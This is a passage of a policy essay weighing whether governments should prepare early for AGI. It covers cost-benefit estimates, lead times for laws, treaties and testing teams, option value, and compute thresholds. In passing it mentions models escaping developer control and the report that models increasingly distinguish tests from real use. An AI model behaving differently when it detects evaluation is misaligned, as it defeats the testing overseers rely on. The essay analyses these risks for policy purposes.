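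These assumptions about value are deliberately cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. The weak part of the argument is the estimated reduction, and they admit that a full defence of it would take more space than they have. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match everything known about this one, and claim, as a matter of judgment, that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. On their cautious values, the projects are not worth $400 billion if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, and nobody could tell 0.06 from 0.1 by observation.

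Their result is also less about AI than the argument's title might suggest. The costs they itemise come to about $320 billion, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion. About $300 billion would go on biological threats, and they show that this spending would pay for itself if it made another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 modestly less likely. A government could therefore accept all of this and still be undecided about AGI.

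On the same cautious values, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending on its own if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley take their estimate of the AI risk from Toby Ord, who in 2020 put it at 10% over a century, or roughly 1% per decade if the risk is constant. On that estimate, the money has to remove less than 0.2% of the risk. For a sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller, it would have to remove about 15%, which is much harder to promise.

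The $10 billion covers research and policy design, but not what the public would lose if the resulting policies slowed AI down, which could be a large loss. Jones (2025) examines what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer, they should accept a risk as high as 33%. If it loses its value faster, they should accept 2% or less. But if the same AI also halved death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, even the people in the second case should accept about 25%, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. A rule that delayed such cures would also lead to deaths, and a minister considering restrictions has to take those deaths into account.

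### The asymmetry argument

Many people who want to prepare for AGI argue, without calculating, that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much, so governments should prepare. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) makes a strong version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will do research so fast this century that a hundred years of technological progress happen in under ten. Much of the useful preparation, he argues, would waste little if this never happens and be enormously valuable if it does. Anyone who waits for certainty will be too late.

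The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues applies the same argument to government. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s with no preparations in place, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvised. If it arrived in 2050 instead, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have spent money early on experts, testing and monitoring, but it could have used all three in the meantime.

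The review also presents the case against preparing, beginning with opportunity cost, since money spent on a speculative future is not available for present problems or for useful applications of AI. The critics add that hasty or badly designed rules also do damage. Large companies can afford to comply with them, and small ones often can't. Limits on openly published models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and limits on capability can weaken the AI tools that defenders use. Some research never starts, and nobody can count the discoveries it would have produced. Officials tend to give these drawbacks too little weight because they are spread out and slow to appear, whereas a disaster is vivid. Finally, the critics say the argument for preparing can justify almost any amount of spending, since a supporter can defend every further expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

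In the invented example, the loss from being unprepared is 100 times the cost of the programme, yet the programme needs a 20% chance of AGI arriving to break even and a 30% chance to beat the alternative. Comparing the loss with the cost is not enough to decide whether to prepare, because the decision also depends on the chance of arrival and the share of the loss that the programme averts.

Damage from preparation raises the threshold further. If the programme also imposed 5 billion of harm on businesses and researchers whether or not AGI came, the chance of arrival would have to reach 40%. Preparation can also make the arrival of AGI more dangerous. In an interview published by RAND, Jim Mitre says a crash programme to build AGI first would make sense for a country that cared only about keeping its lead, but might provoke China into a race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of losing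 control of an AI, but might let another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. MacAskill sees a similar problem with merging all AGI development into one project, which could ease the pressure to cut corners on safety but would put great power in a few hands. If the invented programme averted 5% of the expected loss but added 2% through such side effects, it would need a 50% chance of arrival to beat the alternative.

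The objection that the argument justifies any amount of spending is fair when people make the argument without numbers, but with numbers, spending has a limit. In Jones's model, each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, and in a third of his runs it is best to spend nothing. The limit disappears only if people can make the loss as large as they like. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to fund projects like sealed underground colonies, each for a minute reduction in risk. Voters would vote that government out. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use the ordinary value of a statistical life instead.

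The asymmetry argument is sound for cheap preparations. A government that trains a few dozen people to test AI models loses little if AGI is 40 years away, and those people can test current models in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues also accept the argument for this kind of capacity, and recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. The argument is much weaker for a law that restricts what companies may build, because people outside government bear most of the cost of such a law, whether or not AGI arrives.

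### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In the thought experiment philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your wallet and promises in return a benefit so large that handing it over seems worthwhile even if there is only a minute chance he is telling the truth. Nearly everyone thinks you should keep the wallet. Critics say that spending to prevent an AI catastrophe is the same mistake as handing it over, because it lets a huge imagined loss outweigh everything else. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about invasion by aliens.

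The usual reply is that the chance of AGI isn't tiny. Ord gives about 20% for transformative AI within five years. The case for caution in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* needs only a 1% chance of superintelligence in that time. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but get hopelessly confused somewhere around 1 in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* likewise argues that the worry about Pascalian reasoning is misplaced for attempts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

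This reply relies on the wrong probability, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* explains. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time to send all of humanity to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still refuse, because the chance that your wallet makes any difference is close to zero. A planner therefore has to ask how likely her programme is to change the outcome.

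A government programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe can be well above zero. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving during the period, that one arrival in ten would end in catastrophe without the programme, and that the programme would prevent one in 20 of those catastrophes. The programme then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Governments regulate much smaller risks. Shulman and Thornley note that agencies often value a life by asking what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. So the objection fails against a serious programme when forecasters give AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within a few years. It still holds against a measure that has almost no chance of working, however likely AGI is.

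A commenter on the post points out that the stranger in the coin example can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety could also do harm. People who work on AI safety think that some of their colleagues' respected projects increase the danger, but they disagree about which ones. If a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and almost the same chance of causing one, its net benefit may be negative or too small to justify it.

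### The chance that the preparation works

Planners have far more evidence about when AGI might arrive than about whether a given preparation would help. Jones had to draw numbers for the effect of preparation from a wide range, and Shulman and Thornley had to rely on their own judgment. Their work is careful, but these numbers are its least supported inputs.

The effect of a programme is easier to judge when officials break it into steps. For example, a power to order a developer to halt a dangerous training run works only if Parliament passes it in time, someone in government learns of the danger before the run is finished, and the order reaches the computers, which may be in another country. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 30% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the power works 6% of the time. Officials can investigate each step without forecasting AGI. They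 can hold an exercise to time how long it takes to issue an order, or check how many of the relevant data centres are in their jurisdiction. They can also use a low figure for one step to decide where to spend money.

The minister can then work out how effective the programme must be to justify its funding under a given forecast. In the invented example, where spending the money on enforcement would prevent 15 billion of present harm, the programme must avert 7.5% of the loss if the chance of arrival is 20%, and about 2% if the chance is 76%. If her officials can make a good case that it would avert 10%, she should fund it on either forecast. If they can't credibly claim more than 1%, she should spend the money on enforcement even if she believes the earliest dates. The choice of forecast changes her decision only if the programme would avert between about 2% and 7.5% of the loss.

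## How long preparation takes

Even an effective programme is useless if AGI arrives before it is ready. A programme's lead time, L, is the time between starting work and having something ready to use. If T is the time from now until AGI arrives, a programme started now will be ready in time if T is greater than L. Its chance of being ready in time is P(T > L), which is the probability a forecaster gives to AGI arriving after the programme's finishing date.

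On Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that a measure is finished before AGI arrives is 72% if the work ends with the current American presidential term, in January 2029, 37% if it ends one term later, and 24% if it ends two terms later. A delay, whether from starting late or taking longer over the work, lowers this chance by the probability that AGI arrives during the delay. Finishing in January 2033 instead of January 2029 therefore lowers it by 35 percentage points, nearly half, and finishing in 2037 lowers it by another 13. If the measure would avert 50 billion of losses (an invented figure), the delay to 2033 costs 17.5 billion on average and the further delay to 2037 costs another 6.5 billion.

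A measure finished before AGI arrives may lapse before it is needed. Kokotajlo gives at least a 10% chance that expert-level AI will not exist by 2050, and few governments would keep an unused emergency plan in working order until then. If officials finished a measure in January 2029 and maintained it for eight years, there is a 72% chance that it would be ready before AGI arrived, but only a 48% chance that AGI would arrive while it was still working.

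A project that takes years to pay off can still be worth starting, though the delay lowers its expected value. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, getting a publishing deal, writing, and a year or more for readers to respond. He used to think it was too late to write another, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, because it is often several times better than the next.

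### Lead times on record

The European Union could not enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, until five years and three months after proposing it. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that these developers have had duties since August 2025, but enforcement started only on 2 August 2026. This count excludes the preparatory work, which the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) traces back to policy papers from 2018.

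Half of the five years came after the negotiators reached their deal, so a minister who counts only the time until her bill passes could badly underestimate its lead time. Lead times can also grow after a law passes. In June 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into products.

The regulation that postponed those rules also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and it applies from 2 December, less than seven months later. The original Act took almost 32 months to go from agreement to enforcement against general-purpose models. Legislators could move faster this time partly because they only had to add to the existing Act's list of prohibitions.

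Britain built a team to test AI models almost as quickly. In June 2023 its technology department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Less than eight months later, by 5 February 2024, the team had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release, according to *Third progress report* by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024). By May it had more than 30 researchers and had published its first results. The institute now has over 100 technical staff.

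Other governments may find this hard to copy. The institute recruited people who had already spent years at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By January 2024 its team had a combined 168 years of experience with frontier AI. A government that had to train such people itself would need longer to prepare. The institute also needed no new law, because leading companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models. Even so, GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures and slow security clearances that hinder specialists.

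Treaties are usually much slower. Countries began formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and signed it in January 1993. The first inspections took place in June 1997, about 17 years after work began. A treaty between two countries can be quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981 and began inspections in July 1988, less than seven years later, even though the Soviet side walked out of the talks for more than a year.

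Some of that time goes into inventing ways for each side to check on the other. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord recalled that the superpowers proved they were destroying bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. He thinks people find such solutions only after working on the problem for a long time. Researchers can do this work before governments agree to talk, which could shorten a later negotiation.

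The table applies these lead times to work begun in October 2026. Some entries are ranges because Kokotajlo and Ord have given only certain points on their curves. Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI that equals top experts, while Ord's is for transformative AI.

| Preparation | Lead time on record | Ready | In time, on Kokotajlo's forecast | In time, on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing team, as in Britain | 8 months | June 2027 | Roughly 90% | Over 90% |
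| Major new law with enforcement, as in the EU | 5 years 3 months | January 2032 | 37% to 50% | A little under 80% |
| Treaty between two countries, with inspections | 6 years 7 months | May 2033 | Just under 37% | 50% to 80% |
| Treaty among many countries, with inspections | About 17 years | 2043 | 10% to 24% | Under 50% |

The disagreement over when AGI will arrive matters most for slow preparations. The two forecasts give the testing team almost the same chance of being ready in time, so a minister can fund it without choosing between the forecasts. The forecasts give a major law very different chances. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert figures, even the 17-year treaty would have a 60% to 80% chance of being ready in time.

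Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including heads of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, governments would have to do much of their institutional preparation far faster, or it might come too late. Sarma and colleagues call this an argument for urgency. That argument holds for anything officials can finish in four years, but urgency helps little with a treaty that takes 17 years unless it also speeds up the negotiations.

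### Quick and slow preparations

A contingency plan is probably the quickest preparation, because a few officials can write one in months without new legislation. It can name who takes charge if a model escapes its developer's control, and list the government's existing powers and whom to call at each company. Requiring developers to report dangerous incidents needs a legal basis, but legislators can add the requirement to an existing law, as the EU did with its new ban.

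A ministry can hire 20 experts in a year, but giving thousands of officials enough experience to tell when an AI's advice is wrong takes longer. Income support for people who lose their work to machines is also slow to set up, even if parliament approves it quickly. Before the first payment, the government has to build a register of who qualifies, connect it to current earnings records, and test the software and the appeals process.

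Officials can shorten these lead times by starting with the slowest step. A government could build the register now and decide later whether to make the payments and how large they should be. Once the register was built, the remaining lead time would be months. Similarly, new funding can be put to use sooner if the institution receiving it already exists. In October 2026 the British government pledged a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute has a team that can start using its share at once, while the laboratory still has to be set up.

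### What can be left to more advanced AI

The time preparation takes would matter less if AI could soon do the work itself. One argument for waiting is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and make all other preparation useless, while one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems for us. On this view, people only need to work now on alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals.

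MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse accept part of this. They argue that if AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, extra money for searching by hand matters only until that AI arrives, because the AI will then find far more than the earlier searches did. They would also leave most work on advanced nanotechnology until later, because the technology will probably arrive late in any burst of AI-driven progress, but they want a few people to become experts in it.

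Other problems could arise before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. It would then control the more capable later systems, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power. AI might also become good at mass persuasion before it becomes good at helping society resist it.

The chance to deal with some problems comes well before the problems themselves. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies today by refusing to work for the reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

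Human institutions also have delays that intelligence doesn't remove. Politicians serve fixed terms, and companies take months or years to replace a chief executive. In 2020 a key American meeting on authorising Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been one reason. Inventing the vaccine faster would not have shortened that notice period. Rules can also delay the use of AI itself. British and American officials who handle sensitive material can't easily use the best models available to the public, so a government might not be allowed to use excellent advice that those models could give.

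Their most original argument is that some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner will control all the world's resources. Both might prefer a guaranteed 80–20 split, because the first part of such vast wealth would give a country most of what it wants. If each values a share s at √s, the United States values its guaranteed share at about 0.89 and the gamble at 0.8, while China values its share at about 0.45 and the gamble at 0.2. But once the United States has won, it can keep everything, which it values at 1, so it has no selfish reason to accept a share it values at 0.89.

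This shows why the two countries might sign, but not why the winner would keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the agreement is binding and concede that it is very hard to make such promises credible. The bargain also requires the rivals to have compatible beliefs about their chances. If each were 80% sure of winning, each would demand at least 64% of the total, since √0.64 is 0.8, and no split would satisfy both. The argument is stronger inside a democracy, where courts and elections already exist to enforce a rule against any small group taking control of the government.

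### Whether early plans will fit

A preparation can be ready in time and still be wrong for the AI that arrives. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that much policy work aimed at superintelligence is "bound to miss the point" because nobody yet knows enough about such systems, the risks they will pose or the governments that will face them. He expects policymakers to see what comes next, and voters to accept proposals on the right scale, only after companies have deployed human-level AI.

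Leicht's argument assumes that years, or at least a significant period, will separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and it doesn't cover a rapid intelligence explosion. If the gap lasts ten years, a government could start work on even a law like the EU's after human-level AI arrives and still finish it before superintelligence. If the gap lasts one year, only plans and teams that already exist will be useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress closer to the fast case, so much of their disagreement with Leicht comes from different views of how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level.

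Leicht's objection applies most to specific rules. The EU's drafters had to add duties for general-purpose models after publishing their first proposal. Ord notes that transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. He is less enthusiastic about plans tailored to today's companies and technology if AGI arrives late. If a detailed law has a 40% chance of being ready in time, and a 50% chance of fitting the technology if it is ready, it has only a 20% chance of being useful.

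Leicht still wants some work to start now, on AI's effects on jobs, fair access to AI around the world, and governments' ability to understand it. He fears that human-level AI will throw politics into turmoil just when good decisions matter most, and warns that if a state waits for a sudden shock before building its capacity to act, it may be too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse make much the same argument about lead time when they recommend training officials and improving decision-making in general, partly because such work also helps with unforeseen problems.

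Leicht's objection weakens their case most when applied to precedents. If a space treaty signed in 2027 lasts 60 years, its mistakes could last as long as its good provisions, and its drafters will have known little about the AI it has to govern. The drafters could reduce that danger by setting a date for renegotiation, but this would also make it easier for a future winner to escape the treaty.

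## What is gained and lost by waiting for evidence

Early rules may not fit the AI that arrives, so a minister has a reason to wait until she knows more. But waiting is risky, because the evidence may come too late to use. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land, factories and pollution.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how valuable it would be if left alone. A government that waits can still develop the land later, but it can't undo development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They argued that a company that builds a factory today loses the chance to see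 next year's prices first, and should count that loss as part of the factory's cost.

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until she knows more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the environmental and business versions lead to the same formula, though later work by Traeger treats them as related but distinct. Suppose a measure costs C and averts a loss L if the country turns out to need it. Let θ be 1 if the country needs it and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for the average over both possibilities. Someone who learns θ before choosing gets E[max(0, θL − C)] on average. Someone who has to choose first gets max(0, E[θL] − C). The option value is the difference:

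E[max(0, θL − C)] − max(0, E[θL] − C)

The value of information from waiting can't be negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn. But it is zero if they learn nothing, and OECD's *Quasi-option value* also stresses that delay achieves nothing if it can't reduce ignorance.

Suppose a minister is considering a measure that costs 10. There is a 30% chance that the country will need it, in which case it averts a loss of 60. Acting now is worth 30% of 60, minus 10, which is 8. If she waits and the evidence is certain to come in time, she pays only if the country needs the measure, so waiting is worth 30% of 50, or 15. The option value is the difference, 7, which equals the 70% chance that the measure isn't needed multiplied by the 10 she would then save.

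However, the evidence may come too late to finish the measure before the harm occurs. If q is the chance that it comes in time, waiting is worth 15q, which exceeds 8 only when q is above about 53%. The longer the measure takes to finish, the lower q is.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if evidence is certain to come in time | Chance of timely evidence needed for waiting to win |
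|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| The measure costs 5 | 13 | 16.5 | 79% |
| The chance of needing it is 20% | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| The chance of needing it is 60% | 26 | 30 | 87% |
| The measure averts a loss of 600 | 170 | 177 | 96% |
| Half the cost comes back if the country doesn't need it | 11.5 | 15 | 77% |

Waiting works best when a measure is expensive, hard to undo and probably unnecessary. When the loss it could prevent is very large compared with its cost, the minister should wait only if she is almost sure she will be warned in time.

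Few people have measured option values in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AGI, because officials know so little about how much of the loss a given measure would prevent.

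### Sunk costs and lasting harm

Irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting now, though people often cite it as a reason for caution. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, distinguishes two kinds that "work in opposite directions". A power company that installs equipment to cut pollution can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which favours waiting. Pollution that stays in the air or kills an ecosystem favours acting now, because a later policy can't undo it.

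Pindyck's worked example shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years this figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. If 2% of the pollutant disappears each year and the government discounts the future at 4%, adopting the policy now has a net value of $0.5 billion under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But waiting ten years and acting only if the damage rises is worth $87 million more. If only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year, acting now is better by $162 million.

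AI policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. A company that has rebuilt its products to comply with a rule can't recover the expense if parliament repeals the rule, and repeal won't create the start-ups that the rule deterred. But without a rule, a developer may publish a model's weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Everyday uses of AI may also be hard to reverse. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

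### Two economic models with different advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The damage in each sector grows with the technology's capability.

Society learns about the danger as time passes, since each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology will cause a disaster and assume that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. On their formula, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain exceeds its expected loss,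 which is the current annual chance of disaster, times the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, times the loss it would then suffer.

In their main example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology can't return to the old one. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new one if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption partly because it makes a disaster worse, and partly because it makes future output more valuable compared with today's, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

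Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or letting companies use it freely in low-risk sectors while barring it from the most dangerous ones until the chance of disaster has fallen. They urge caution in interpreting their conclusions and, for simplicity, assume that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information comes with time, whatever the government decides.

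In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that some harms become visible only when people use AI. In his two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes society more likely to discover any harm before the second. If society can then withdraw the AI, adopting it quickly may be worthwhile even when society expects a net loss in the first period.

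Suppose, with invented figures, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful AI would also do damage of 4, and that results in the second period count for 90% of those in the first. The chance that the AI is harmful is 30%. Adopting it loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that no harm appears and society can safely continue, which adds 0.63, so adoption gains 0.43 overall. Without the chance to learn, society should adopt the AI only if the risk is below 25%. With it, the limit rises to about 39%. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the formula for this limit where its own calculation requires a plus.)

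Gans advises more caution when society can't withdraw the AI. The table shows how being able to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How society learns of the harm | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may begin on a small scale |
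| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

The right advice depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs or building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as when students lose motivation or a new algorithm changes behaviour across a social network. Bias in hiring software may also show up only in use, but an employer can stop using it. Before a model's release, testers can check whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. Delay makes more sense for this danger because testing can reveal it in advance and nobody can undo an attack.

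Neither model deals well with AGI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are evidence that the technology is safe, but ten such years with chatbots would reveal little about a far more capable system that nobody has built yet. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI. If people permanently lost control of an AI, they would learn of the danger by using it but have no second period in which to apply the lesson. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to learn about their risks in the laboratory.

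Learning by doing also means that some people are harmed by the AI while everyone gains the information. Liability can make the company compensate them for some of that harm. In another paper, Gans finds that liability and other measures applied after the event often work better than restrictions in advance. Liability works for a faulty medical device or a biased loan decision, where the victim can sue and the company can pay, but it works poorly for a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

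### The Collingridge dilemma and compute thresholds

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody can foresee its effects. By the time people know what needs changing, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This became known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes a similar choice for AI. A government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but if it waits too long, it may no longer be able to govern the technology effectively.

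Collingridge wanted governments to choose technologies and policies that they could still correct after finding a mistake, rather than try to forecast better. Gans similarly proposes funding several AI designs, so that society has an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs influenced early reactor designs and the industry then stayed with those designs, although others might have been safer or more efficient.

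Governments had to decide which models their first rules on advanced AI would cover before anyone knew how to measure danger directly. They chose training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training begins. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer.

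President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but California reused its 10²⁶ threshold in a law adopted that September. The EU's threshold soon covered far more models than it had at first. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

Some capable models also fell below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters to process each piece of text, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion pieces. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, using a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each piece. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3, and reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on tests of mathematics and programming. Models like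 R1 also do better when they compute for longer before answering, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

The threshold has therefore become a worse measure of danger. It is still more useful for deciding which developers a small regulator should question first, because the companies that spend the most on training still include most of the leading developers. The EU's drafters also made mistakes easier to correct. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. A minister who has to choose a threshold early would do well to copy those provisions.

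### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI's capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers proposed a partial answer in the 2025 *Science* article "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy". They argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, and monitor harms after models are released.

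Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also value evidence, but object to requiring too much of it before regulating. They argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and can also serve an industry that wants to avoid regulation. They compare current calls for more evidence with the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies used such calls to delay action. They also cite "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst", an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies.

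The comparison with tobacco is relevant to the value of waiting because the companies a government might regulate hold much of the evidence it is waiting for. They know what their models did in internal tests and how people misuse them. If they can keep this to themselves, the chance that the evidence reaches the minister in time may be much lower than she supposes. The comparison doesn't show, however, that today's AI companies are hiding a comparable danger.

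Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want the first AI regulations to make it easier to identify and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. This brings them close to Bommasani and his colleagues. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies may do.

Rules that produce evidence are valuable even to someone who would rather wait. If the chance of timely evidence in the invented example is only 40%, waiting is worth 6, less than the 8 from acting now. If a reporting rule raises that chance to 70%, waiting is worth 9.5, even after subtracting 1 for the burden of the rule, and becomes the better choice. A politician who opposes both early restrictions and reporting rules therefore has to explain where the evidence will come from. Winter and Bullock reach a related conclusion, that governments should build their capacity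 to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it.

### Whether waiting will settle the date

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to clear up before it does, and that governments will then have time only for hurried responses. In his view, a minister who waits for certainty has effectively committed herself to "one of the bluntest and least effective options available". If he is right, the chance of timely evidence in the example is small.

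Waiting for evidence has been of some use in estimating when AGI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Ege Erdil's forecasts have moved closer together since 2023, but as of 2026 forecasters still disagree widely. Even the arrival of AGI may not settle the date, since experts already dispute whether it has happened.

A minister can still learn useful things without learning when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues agree with Ord that the uncertainty may remain when important decisions have to be made, but they recommend matching each measure to the evidence that bears on it. Safety measures should respond to what models can do, and help for workers can respond to observed job losses. They also name two developments that should make planners doubt the later dates for AGI: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The length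 of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, doubled in spring 2026 but remained far short of several weeks.

Waiting for such news helps the minister only if it changes her decision. Pindyck found that the value of waiting comes only from good news, because only good news would make a government regret having spent the money. In the invented example, acting is worthwhile if the chance of needing the measure is above about 17%. If the minister put that chance at 30% at the start of 2026 and rapid progress raised her estimate to 45%, waiting would have led her to the same decision later. She would have gained only from evidence that lowered her estimate below 17%. A colleague who started the year at 10% was right to wait, and the same results might have changed his mind.

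## The case for putting present harms first

A minister who is waiting for better evidence about AGI still has this year's money and her one bill to use. Many researchers and campaigners think she should use both on the AI already in service, whatever she later learns about AGI. Some stress that AI is harming people now. Others argue that officials can test rules for existing systems, that talk of AGI benefits the companies building it, or that nobody can define AGI well enough to plan for it. People often treat these as a single argument, but they have different weaknesses.

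### Certain harms and identifiable victims

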